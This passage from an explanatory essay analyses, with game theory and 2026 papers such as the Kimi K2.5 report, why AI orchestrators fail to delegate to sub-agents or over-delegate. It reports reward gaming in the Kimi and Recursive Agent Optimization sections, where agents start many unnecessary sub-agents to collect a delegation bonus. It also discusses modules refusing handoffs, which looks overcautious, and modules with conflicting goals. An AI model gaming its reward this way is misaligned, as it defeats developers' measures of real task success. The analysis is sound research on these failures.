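Very little evidence might be enough to correct the mistake. Suppose A estimates B's reliability as if it had seen B act well once and badly twice. Its estimate is 1/3, so a handoff seems to be worth 2/3 of a point, and A keeps control. One good result from B would raise the estimate to 2/4, and a second would raise it to 3/5, at which point A should hand off. But A never collects these results, because it maximises the payoff of the current run and estimates that a trial would earn 1/3 of a point less than keeping control. A module that planned over many runs might accept that loss to get the information.

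Self-confirming equilibrium and the learning model describe different faults. In the learning model, B is bad, and A is right to hand off rarely. A has no beliefs in this model, only a probability of handing off, which training lowers whenever handoffs score below 1. In a self-confirming equilibrium, B may be excellent. The fault in the learning model can lead to the self-confirming one. An orchestrator that learned to avoid a weak sub-agent will go on avoiding its stronger replacement unless something makes it try the replacement.

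### Serial collapse in Kimi K2.5

The February 2026 technical report on *Kimi K2.5* describes how the Kimi team tried to keep its orchestrator out of serial collapse. The orchestrator can create sub-agents and run them in parallel, a system the team calls Agent Swarm. Its reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first part of the reward, r_parallel, is a bonus for creating sub-agents, intended to counter serial collapse. On its own, it would encourage the opposite fault, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The middle part, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last part, r_perf, measures how well the system solved the task. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the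 task result counts.

In the learning model, a bonus b for handing off changes A's slope from 2q − 1 to 2q − 1 + b. With q at 0.2, any bonus above 0.6 makes A hand off more, which gives B the practice it needs. The developers can remove the bonus before B is reliable. If they remove it when p is 0.4 and q is 0.3, p + q is 0.7, and the modules reach the full handoff without further help. If they remove it when p is 0.25 and q is 0.22, p + q is 0.47, and A goes back to working alone. The timing therefore matters, but the report does not give the schedule, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no theory of how to choose one.

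Two other features of the training favour delegation. The first is the choice of tasks. The team wrote artificial prompts that call for wide searches over many independent sources or for several lines of reasoning at once, and added realistic work such as downloading large numbers of files. A single agent has difficulty finishing these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contain no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel. In the running example, these tasks lower the reward for keeping control. If A could get only 0.3 alone, a handoff would be worth trying as soon as q exceeded 0.15.

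The other is how the team counts time. A run's "critical steps" are the orchestrator's own steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps reduces the total to 16, but adding ten idle sub-agents does not reduce it at all. Because the limit in training applies to critical steps, the orchestrator can fit in more work only by dividing the task well.

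The team gives two reasons for keeping the sub-agents frozen. It is hard to tell from a final answer, right or wrong, which sub-agents worked correctly and should be rewarded. Training everything at once is also unstable. To save computation, the team began with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later. This may have made early delegation especially unattractive, since the sub-agents were weakest then, although the bonuses were also largest.

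Because the sub-agents are frozen, their lack of practice also cannot explain serial collapse in this system. The orchestrator can still improve or stagnate at dividing tasks, writing instructions and combining answers, and it practises these skills only in runs where it delegates. One could therefore read q as the quality of a whole handoff, to which the orchestrator contributes, and the learning model would then apply inside a single module. This inference is not in the Kimi report, but it would explain how an orchestrator could get stuck even with competent sub-agents.

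### What the Kimi results support

The finished system does better with sub-agents than without them:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| The Kimi team's in-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score three to more than four times as fast as a single agent. So on these tasks a good handoff seems to be worth more than keeping control, as the running example assumes, and an orchestrator that had collapsed into working alone would have done worse.

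The largest of these gains depends partly on how the team tested the single agent. It scored 60.6% when it had no way to clear its memory and the team counted any task that overflowed its context window as a failure. When it could discard its history at that point, it scored 74.9%, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Most of the advantage on BrowseComp may therefore come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context. The team designed the tasks in the in-house benchmark to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is not surprising.

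None of this shows that the bonuses prevented serial collapse. Showing that would take an ablation, a comparison run with one ingredient removed and the rest unchanged, and the Kimi report presents none for the reward terms. It shows accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together during training, but it includes no run that collapsed and does not state how often collapse occurred. The orchestration survey also notes that the public material has too little detail on ablations, data and the optimiser for others to reproduce the method.

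The report also doesn't show that the orchestrator held pessimistic beliefs about its sub-agents. It describes serial collapse as a local optimum, which is a claim about behaviour. An orchestrator can reach such an optimum without estimating what a sub-agent would do, as A does in the learning model. To find out whether expectations are involved, researchers could ask a collapsed orchestrator to predict its sub-agents' results and compare the predictions with the actual results. They could also give it accurate success rates and see whether it starts to delegate.

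The meaning of "serial collapse" is not quite settled. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a product page for the successor model Kimi K2.6, uses the term for an orchestrator that gives everything to a single sub-agent. That orchestrator does hand off control but fails to divide the work. The page describes the same three-part reward, with the two bonuses gradually reduced, and a larger system of up to 300 sub-agents. Its BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, are quite different from those in the technical report, and it gives no test settings that would explain the difference.

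### Later work in 2026

*Kimi K2.5* leaves open how to design a bonus for delegation, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) directly compares two options. It trained agents with a bonus for either the number or the proportion of sub-agents that succeeded, using a weight of 0.4 and 50 training steps for both. With the bonus for number, the agent learned to start many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of sub-agents and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate on the main task fell sharply after step 40. With the bonus for proportion, training remained stable. This supports the Kimi team's worry about spurious parallelism and its decision to reward a completion rate. The comparison does not test whether an agent without any bonus would have stopped delegating.

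Training records also lack results for the option that the orchestrator did not take. When a run with a sub-agent succeeds, there is no way to tell from the record whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone, and a run without a sub-agent provides no information about the sub-agent. As of May 2026, the orchestration survey had found no method that assigns credit for a decision not to create a sub-agent. *E³-Orch* (August 2026) partly addresses this gap by following several alternatives from the same orchestrator decision during training and comparing their results. It keeps the sub-agents frozen, as the Kimi team does. If the alternatives include a handoff that the orchestrator would rarely choose, they provide evidence that a self-confirming equilibrium lacks.

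By November, one project had dropped both the freezing and the bonus. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a research system in which the main agent and its sub-agents are the same model in different roles, updated together. Training gives no extra reward for delegating or for speed, and the main agent learns to delegate from the quality of the final result. The paper objects to frozen sub-agents because developers would train the main agent to work with an old version of the model and then deploy the new version in both roles. Sharing one model may also weaken the trap in the learning model, because what the model learns as the main agent could improve it as a sub-agent too. B's progress would then no longer depend entirely on p. This benefit is plausible, but the paper does not set out to measure it.

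*History Matters* (2026) avoids this problem in another way. It studies a chain of agents A, B and C, each of which can do the task or pass it down. Each agent has a trained policy for doing the task before any of them learns to delegate, so B does not need handoffs from A to learn basic skills. An agent can also compare the others' expected performance and costs before it chooses, so A does not have to guess what B can do.

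*EdgeWise* (2026) provides some evidence about the pressure on A early in training. It trains a small model that runs on a user's device and can delegate to a larger one in the cloud. It tracks the "advantage" of each decision to delegate, a number that is negative when training should make the decision less likely. The advantage was strongly negative at the beginning of reinforcement learning and later rose towards zero. A's slope in the learning model also starts out negative, but the cause in EdgeWise was different. The earlier stage of training had taught the small model the format for delegating but not when to do it, so many of its handoffs were badly timed and could score poorly even if the cloud model was good. EdgeWise evaluates each decision separately so that it can reinforce the appropriate handoffs while discouraging the others.

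Training can shift control away from a dominant module. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three agents called the Logger, the Miner and the Smith work together to make an iron pickaxe, and no central orchestrator decides who acts. Before reinforcement learning, the Logger took about 80% of the turns at step 120 of a task. Afterwards it took 45%, while the Miner's share rose from about 10% to 40% and the Smith's from about 10% to 15%. The Miner and the Smith were both already in use before this training, so the result is consistent with the idea that a little early use can be enough for training to increase a module's share.

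Systems in use in 2026 also seem to suffer from the opposite of serial collapse. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents ran at the same time and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a task in which Kimi Code, a coding agent, had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It set 17 sub-agents to investigate the program's behaviour but none of them to write the new version. Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar problem on the same task and kept investigating and delegating until the deadline. These cases suggest that a high rate of handoffs is not a reliable sign of a healthy chain, though they do not show that bonuses in training caused the excess.

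### Older forms of the same problem

Versions of this trap appeared in hierarchical reinforcement learning before anyone built chains of language models. In that field, a high-level policy chooses among several sub-policies, often called options, each of which controls the agent for a while. Bacon, Harb and Precup's *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017) showed how to train the options and the high-level policy together by gradient ascent on the task reward. Researchers using such methods often found that one option took over the whole task. An option that is slightly better early on gets chosen more, so it improves more while the others go without training. In another common failure, options became shorter until each lasted only a single step.

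Researchers have tried remedies such as penalizing switches between options or rewarding options for behaving differently from one another, but none has become standard. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which reviews this research as background for delegation between modern agents, notes that the options approach still has no explicit mechanism for handling the failure of a sub-policy.

The other parallel is with mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that a router tends to settle on the same few experts, because the experts it favours train faster and it then chooses them even more. The paper also includes the kind of ablation that is missing for Kimi K2.5: without the extra terms in the training objective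 that encourage balanced use, the busiest expert received about 18 times the average load and the model predicted text noticeably worse.

Developers now routinely balance the work among experts. DeepSeek introduced a method with its V3 model that adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses, lowering the number for overused experts and raising it for neglected ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this method to spread work over 512 experts, ten of which handle each piece of text. *Kimi K3* (2026) has 896 experts, with 16 active at a time.

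Router collapse is easier to fix than serial collapse because a router must always choose some expert, roughly equal use is a sensible target, and the router makes a great many choices during training. An orchestrator can decline to delegate, and sometimes it should. The orchestration survey describes a problem more like router collapse, in which an orchestrator sends nearly all its work to one sub-agent that is slightly better than average, and reports no general remedy. Forcing equal use would be a poor remedy, because sub-agents may differ in ability for reasons that more practice would not change.

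## Naive and sophisticated planning when modules want different things

More practice does not help when module B is competent but has a different goal. Suppose A still gets 1 for keeping control, 2 if it hands off and B takes the action A prefers, and 0 if B takes the other action. B, however, gets 1 for the action A prefers and 3 for the other. B would choose the other action and leave A with 0, so A keeps control. This is now the only subgame-perfect outcome, although subgame perfection ruled it out when A and B had the same payoffs.

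Developers can give modules conflicting goals without intending to. If a module gets full credit for tasks it finishes and half credit for tasks a later module finishes, it has an incentive to finish too early. If developers penalize it fully for its own computation and at half that rate for later modules' computation, it has an incentive to pass along work that requires a lot of computation. Economists' results about a person modeled as multiple selves apply to any chain in which each module gives extra weight to its own stage.

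### Three ways to plan

Strotz separated people who recognise that they will abandon their plans from those who do not, whom he called spendthrifts. Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) distinguished naive from sophisticated agents, and economists still use these terms.

A naive planner assumes that later modules will carry out its plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts what later modules will do and chooses accordingly. A committed planner fixes the later choices in advance, so its best plan is carried out. When B prefers the bad action, a naive A hands off control and gets 0, a sophisticated A keeps control and gets 1, and a committed A fixes B's choice, hands off control, and gets 2.

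Strotz thought that people would always prefer commitment if they knew the future for certain. His examples of commitment include insurance policies and Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that people join despite low returns. He thought such arrangements were rare because the future is uncertain, and a person who rules out future options can no longer respond to news. A chain has the same problem, because if A fixes B's action in advance, B cannot use anything it learns later.

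*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* cites Pollak's observation that naive and sophisticated plans always coincide for a consumer with logarithmic utility, whatever weights the consumer gives to different dates. In general, the two plans differ, and the difference can be large in either direction.

### Rewards that grow along the chain

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), a person must do something exactly once within a fixed number of periods. Each period, the person either does it or waits, but anyone who waits until the last period must do it then. The person gives the present full weight and every later period the same lower weight, β, which is one half in the examples.

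In the original story, someone has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In the modular version, these are the rewards for finishing a task at stages 1 to 4 of a chain of four modules. Each module can finish the task or hand off, except the last, which must finish. Each module counts rewards at later stages at half their value.

A time-consistent planner, who weights all stages equally, waits for 13.

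Naive modules assume that their successors will also wait for 13, which is worth 6.5 at half weight:

- Module 1 compares 3 with 6.5 and hands off.
- Module 2 compares 5 with 6.5 and hands off.
- Module 3 compares 8 with 6.5 and finishes.

The naive chain therefore gets 8. Sophisticated modules reason backward from the end:

- Module 4 would have to finish, for 13.
- Module 3 would compare 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and finish.
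- Module 2 would therefore compare 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and finish.
- Module 1 therefore compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, and finishes.

The sophisticated chain gets 3, although every module predicts correctly and takes its best available action. Even by module 1's own weights, a later finish would be better, with stage 3 worth 4 and stage 4 worth 6.5. Module 1 does not hand off control because module 2 would finish too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the sophisticated filmgoer would accept a binding commitment to see either of the last two films.

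Module 1's refusal to hand off control is subgame-perfect. No module is ever indifferent here, so backward induction finds the only subgame-perfect outcome, and requiring subgame perfection would not change the result. Neither would more practice for the later modules or better information about them, because module 1 already predicts their choices correctly. Developers have to change the modules' goals or commit a later module to handing off.

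Changing one module can be enough, but it matters which one. Suppose developers correct a single module so that it gives later stages full weight:

| Module corrected | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Module 1 finishes | 3 |
| Module 1 | Module 1 hands off and module 2 finishes | 5 |
| Module 2 | Modules 1 and 2 hand off and module 3 finishes | 8 |
| Module 3 | All three hand off and module 4 finishes | 13 |

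A commitment that forces the same module to hand off would have the same effect. The most valuable repair is to module 3, which never acts in the uncorrected chain. A developer who read only the records of past runs would see that module 1 did not hand off and would probably repair that module first.

Partially correcting all the modules can also seem to have no effect until the correction passes a threshold. Module 3 hands off only if 13β is more than 8, so β must exceed about 0.615. The chain still stops at 3 when β = 0.59, but it continues to 13 when β = 0.62.

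### Costs that grow along the chain

O'Donoghue and Rabin's other example uses the same numbers as costs. Someone has to spend one of four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film, at a cost of 3, 5, 8 or 13. The reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday is chosen, so each module halves the reward whether it finishes the report or hands off, and only the costs affect the choice.

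A time-consistent planner finishes at stage 1 and pays 3. Each naive module expects the next one to finish, because that would be the cheapest of the remaining stages:

- Module 1 compares a cost of 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, and hands off.
- Module 2 compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and hands off.
- Module 3 compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and hands off.
- Module 4 has to finish and pays 13.

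Sophisticated modules again work backward:

- Module 4 would pay 13.
- Module 3 would compare 8 with 6.5 and hand off.
- Module 2 therefore knows that a handoff would lead to the cost of 13, worth 6.5 to it. Its own cost is 5, so it finishes.
- Module 1 knows that module 2 will finish, and compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5. It hands off.

The sophisticated chain loses 5, while the naive chain loses 13. Each module in the naive chain hands off work it should have done itself, which is the opposite of refusing to hand off.

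O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in their model, a sophisticated person never finishes later than a naive person with the same preferences. The naive person overrates waiting, because of a false belief that future choices will follow the present plan. In a chain, this means that sophisticated modules never make more handoffs than naive ones. Fewer handoffs are an improvement when modules are avoiding costs and usually a loss when they are grabbing rewards. (There are exceptions with rewards, because finishing early can also keep a chain away from a later stage that combines a tempting reward with a larger delayed cost.)

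Sophistication can even make a module finish earlier than a time-consistent planner would. In a third example from the paper, a student can write an essay on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The future benefit is 12, 18 or 18, and the immediate effort is 3, 8 or 13. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, compared with 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But the student gives future benefits and effort only half weight. On Saturday, writing at once would be worth 1 (half of 18, minus 8) and waiting until Sunday would be worth 2.5 (half of 5), so the student would wait. On Friday, the student foresees this and compares writing at once, worth 3 (half of 12, minus 3), with the 2.5 that Sunday's essay is worth, and so writes on Friday. A module in this position would look overcautious to an observer who did not know what its successor would do.

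### Small differences in goals

Even small differences between modules can do serious damage. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that an arbitrarily small bias towards the present can cause severe losses for naive people when costs are immediate, and for sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

Suppose a chain has 30 modules, each module gives later stages a weight of 0.9, and the reward for finishing the task starts at 1 and grows by 10% per stage. To each module, finishing one stage later is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as finishing now. Module 29 therefore finishes rather than leave the task to module 30, module 28 finishes because module 29 would, and so on back to module 1. If finishing instead carries a penalty that grows at the same rate, the penalty looks slightly smaller one stage later, so every naive module hands off and expects the next one to finish the task.

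| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, growing from 1 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 1 |
| Cost, growing from 1 | 1 | 15.9 | 1.1 |

Sophisticated modules do well with costs because they can predict when a handoff will lead to a longer delay. Module 29 would pass the task to module 30, so a handoff by module 28 would delay the finish by two stages. The discounted cost would then be 0.9 × 1.1² = 1.089 times the cost of finishing immediately, so module 28 finishes. By the same reasoning, every even-numbered module would finish, and the task ends at stage 2.

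Modules' goals need to agree more closely in a long chain than in a short one. With a weight of 0.9, a two-module chain loses at most about a tenth of the best reward, but the 30-module chain loses 94%.

### Planning when the modules share a goal

When the modules share their payoffs, predicting B's behavior correctly does not hurt A. In the original running example, a naive A always hands off, and gets 2 if B acts well and 0 if B acts badly. A sophisticated A also hands off and gets 2 if B would act well, but it keeps control and gets 1 if B would act badly.

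This suggests a way to detect when modules have different goals, although nobody seems to have tried it on AI modules. By the backward-induction proof, modules that share a goal and act sensibly on what they know will reach the best available plan if they are given accurate forecasts of one another's choices. In the reward chain, accurate forecasts instead reduce the result from 8 to 3. So if better forecasts make a system perform worse, its developer has reason to suspect that the modules have different goals.

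Naive planning has one advantage in training, since a naive A keeps handing off to a poor B and so gives it practice. It costs the system payoff in the meantime, and it achieves nothing if B's goal is the problem. (When later modules make plain errors, a sophisticated A has to predict their error rates as well as their aims.)

### One player per time step in reinforcement learning

AI researchers have mostly used these ideas for a single agent whose preferences change over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, model such an agent as a game with one player per time step, where each player has its own weights for the rewards at each step.

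One of their examples has the same structure as the running example. The first player weights rewards in the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. It can stop with a reward of 4, which it values at 8, or take a reward of 1 and go on. The next player then chooses between a reward of 3 immediately and a reward of 1 followed by 3 a step later. Counting the initial reward of 1, the first player values these two paths at 5 and 9. The next player weights its own step by 3 and the following step by 1, so it values the two options at 9 and 6 and chooses the one that the first player values less. A naive first player goes on and ends up with 5. A sophisticated one stops and gets 8, while one that could bind its successor would get 9.

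Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each player's weights for the remaining steps are a multiple of the first player's. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. So a module that gets twice A's payoff in every ending has the same goal as A, and the two can conflict only if their payoffs are not proportional.

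The paper then proves that a subgame-perfect policy exists even with an endless sequence of players, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing in expectation. Backward induction needs a last player, so the proof first makes the game finite by removing all rewards after some step. It then moves that step later and later. Some sequence of subgame-perfect policies from these finite games converges to a limit, which is subgame-perfect in the endless game.

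Although subgame-perfect policies exist, Lattimore and Hutter write that it is not always clear philosophically that one should be played. They add a practical objection, that there can be several such policies with different values. In their example, a player at step t can stop for a reward of t/(t + 1) or go on, and each player counts only rewards at its own step and the next. Naive players always go on, each intending to stop at the next step, so they never get a reward. There are two subgame-perfect policies. In one, the players at odd steps would stop, for a reward of 1/2 at step 1. In the other, those at even steps would stop, for a reward of 2/3 at step 2. The first player can choose the second policy by going on, but only if the others expect the same policy. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, had already argued that consistent planning needs a stricter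 condition than subgame perfection. Lattimore and Hutter advise avoiding the problem by giving agents time-consistent weights.

### Learning with conflicting selves

Later work studies how an agent could learn such policies. Cao and Wang's *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) says that earlier reinforcement learning algorithms for these problems mainly computed the committed policy, the one that looks best at the start. This policy is useful only if something makes the agent follow it. It may also require the agent to keep track of time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that an earlier attempt to use non-exponential weights in deep reinforcement learning overlooked the need for policies that change with time.

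Cao and Wang instead look for policies that a sophisticated agent would keep to. They study policy iteration, a method that repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it. The method converges when the agent discounts the future strongly enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting and only one equilibrium, where the method can alternate forever between two other policies.

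Lattimore and Hutter's endless chain shows this kind of cycle. Each module would do better to stop if all of them plan to go on, but better to go on if all of them plan to stop, since the next module would then stop for a slightly larger reward. When all the modules update their plans at once, they switch back and forth indefinitely. A finite chain does not cycle indefinitely, because the last module's best action does not depend on what the others do, and the others can then settle their plans one at a time, working backward from the end.

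Even without a cycle, time inconsistency makes learning less reliable. In ordinary policy iteration, each update makes the policy at least as good as before. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) notes that this property fails under time inconsistency, which makes errors in each update more damaging. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) trained an agent by trial and error on two investment problems and got close to the theoretical equilibrium in both. For one of them, they also trained an agent with ordinary exponential discounting, and its learned policy varied notably less from run to run.

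The benefit of sophisticated planning in these studies depends on the problem, as it does in O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) compares naive and sophisticated planning in a control problem where the agent is penalized for effort and for ending up in the wrong place. The sophisticated strategy has a strictly lower expected cost, and its advantage grows with a penalty parameter. These studies concern investors and controllers, so applying them to chains of language models is an inference. But they suggest that developers who train modules with conflicting goals should expect less stable training as well as worse results.

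### Inferring a module's goal from its choices

Different goals and different ways of planning can produce the same behaviour, which makes diagnosis hard. In the sophisticated reward chain, Module 1 finishes the task for a reward of 3, although its own weights rank finishing at stage 4 highest. An observer who assumed that Module 1 could choose any of the four endings would wrongly conclude that it ranked the first one highest.

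Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman address this problem for human choices in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their simulated people discount an outcome at delay d by the factor 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. A naive agent predicts its later choices as if it will still measure delays from now, while a sophisticated agent predicts that it will measure them from the moment it chooses.

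In their main example, Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The method takes the observed path and assigns probabilities to the combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and planning type that could have produced it. If Alice is naive, for example, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop.

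The method can reach a different conclusion from a simple count of choices. From three episodes in which an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is a weak test, since it measures agreement with human guesses and the majority was small. The authors call for alternatives to human judgment as a standard.

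Their examples also show how easily several explanations can fit the same behavior. If a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Similarly, a module that refuses to hand off may have a different goal, correctly predict that its successor has a different goal, or hold a false belief about a good successor. Developers would need to vary the successor or the rewards and see whether the refusal changes, because more observations of the same refusal would not separate these cases.

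Language models show measurable time preferences, and prompts can shift them. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between earlier and later outcomes under prompts that favoured either the present or the future. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt favoured the future. Two copies of one model with different system prompts could therefore weigh the same later stage differently, although the study did not test models in a chain.

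In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) observed language models in three games in which private gain conflicts with a shared interest. To separate goals from planning, they jointly estimated each model's preferences, how much it discounted the future, and how often it looked only one step ahead. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in these games, while estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. So asking a module about its goals is probably a poor substitute for observing its handoff decisions.

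### Professor Procrastinate

Sophisticated planning treats the later modules' bad behavior as fixed. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should do this when the bad behavior will be its own. The standard case comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He could write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. That would be worse than if he declined and someone else wrote it.

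If accepting and writing is worth 2, declining is worth 1, and accepting but not writing is worth 0, this is the running example with a bad B. The professor is A when he is invited and B when he is at his desk.

Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that he should compare what would actually happen under each option. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 1, so he should decline. Possibilists hold that he should follow the best course of action open to him over time, which begins with accepting, so he should accept.

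The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to accept only because he is disposed to neglect a duty to write, and if his character were worse, he would escape even more duties. Jackson and Pargetter partly answer this by holding that he still ought to accept and write. But this means that he ought to accept and write, and also ought not to accept, which many philosophers find implausible. The main objection to possibilism is that its advice predictably leads to the worst result, so an editor who knows the professor well would hope that he declines.

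Sophisticated planning gives the same answer as actualism. Naive planning gives the same answer as possibilism, but for a different reason. A naive professor accepts because he falsely believes that he will write the review. A possibilist can know that the professor won't write it and still say that he ought to accept.

For a modular system, the dispute depends on who counts as the agent. Possibilists usually don't treat an agent's own future conduct as fixed, but they do treat other people's conduct as part of the circumstances. If A and B are separate agents, both sides can agree that A should not hand control to B when B would act badly. If the whole system is one agent, the possibilist can say that the system ought to hand off and act well. The actualist answer gives a developer the better rule for A while B remains as it is, because the user gets 1 instead of 0. The possibilist answer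 helps the developer see that the fault is in B's conduct, not in A's refusal to hand off.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) proposes a way to get the benefits of commitment without an outside device. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and later carries it out because it adopted that plan, even when it would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute professor accepts the invitation and writes the review.

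In the reward chain, the plan would be to wait for 13. A resolute module 3 would hand off even though finishing is worth 8 to it and handing off is worth only 6.5. Modules 1 and 2 could predict this and hand off too.

The usual objection is that module 3 has no reason to cooperate when its turn comes. The earlier modules have already handed off and nothing it does can change that, so by its own weights, handing off only gives up 1.5. If it hands off anyway, a critic can say that its goal has changed or that it has made a mistake. McClennen replies that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones by their own standards. This is true of module 3, which prefers the 6.5 to the reward of 3 in the sophisticated chain, where the task ends at stage 1. The two sides disagree over whether a benefit from being disposed to follow the plan is also a reason to follow it once the benefit is secure.

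Huntley and Troffaes compare subtree perfectness with McClennen's similar requirement, separability. The two are equivalent for an agent that sticks to its original plan. A resolute agent keeps the plan and gives up separability, so a developer who tests module 3 without the plan would see it finish for 8 and might wrongly predict that it would do the same in the full chain.

Developers can try to build modules that follow a plan whether or not resolute choice is rational. The simplest method is to write the plan into each module's instructions, but how well this works is uncertain. Abels and colleagues prompted language models with 24 different sets of priorities. The models' behaviour broadly reflected those priorities, but the strength of each priority varied between models and games. A module told to wait for 13 might therefore do so in one setting but take the immediate 8 in another,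 and module 1 would need to predict which before handing off. Payments or binding rules could make module 3's handoff more dependable. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies the computational side of a related problem, in which an agent overweights the present and a planner with full foresight steers it through a set of essential tasks without causing it to give up.

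## When the later modules really do make mistakes

Suppose A and B have the same goal, B has had plenty of practice, and A predicts its behaviour correctly, but B still fails some of the time. Improving A's predictions will not remove these failures. Whether A should hand off depends on how often they happen and how serious each one is.

### The error rate at which a handoff stops paying

Let k be the value of keeping control, g the value of a handoff that B carries out well, and b the value of one that B gets wrong, with k between b and g. If B errs with probability e, a handoff is worth (1 − e)g + eb on average. This is more than k when

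e < (g − k)/(g − b).

The numerator is the gain from a good handoff over keeping control, and the denominator is the loss from an error by B. In the running example, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or one half.

Other payoffs can make the threshold much stricter. If a good handoff is worth 1.1 instead of 2, A should hand off only if B fails in at most 9% of cases. If a good handoff is still worth 2 but a bad one does serious damage, such as deleting a customer's files, and is worth −18, the limit is 5%, so A should keep control even if B succeeds 94% of the time. A handoff may also use time or computation worth c, whether or not it succeeds. This changes the limit to (g − c − k)/(g − b), which in the running example falls from 50% to 30% when c is 0.4.

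If A makes the wrong choice, it loses the distance between B's error rate e and the threshold, multiplied by g − b. A loses only 0.1 by keeping control when B errs 45% of the time, but 0.8 when B errs 10% of the time. A rough estimate of e is often good enough, because A is most likely to choose wrongly when e is near the threshold, where the two options are worth almost the same.

### Errors along a chain

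Suppose n modules follow A, each independently errs 10% of the time, and a single error reduces the payoff to 0. The expected payoff of a handoff is then 2 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Later modules | Value of a handoff | Value of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1 |

A should hand off to six such modules but not to seven, even though the modules are equally reliable in both cases. If a developer saw that A wasn't handing off and forced it to, the system would do slightly worse with seven modules and would lose three quarters of its payoff with twenty.

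Longer chains need more reliable modules. If there are ten later modules, each must err less than 6.7% of the time, and if there are a hundred, each must err less than 0.7% of the time. Cutting each module's error rate from 10% to 5% extends the longest worthwhile chain from six later modules to thirteen.

These figures depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when the modules are copies of one model and tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose each module errs 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average error rate is still 10%, but all seven modules succeed together 60% of the time instead of 48%, and a handoff is worth 1.21. If A can tell the two kinds of task apart, it can hand off the easy ones, worth 2 each, and keep the hard ones, worth 1 each, for an average of 1.5. A can therefore refuse to hand off too often if it relies on a single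 average error rate.

### Selten's vanishing mistakes

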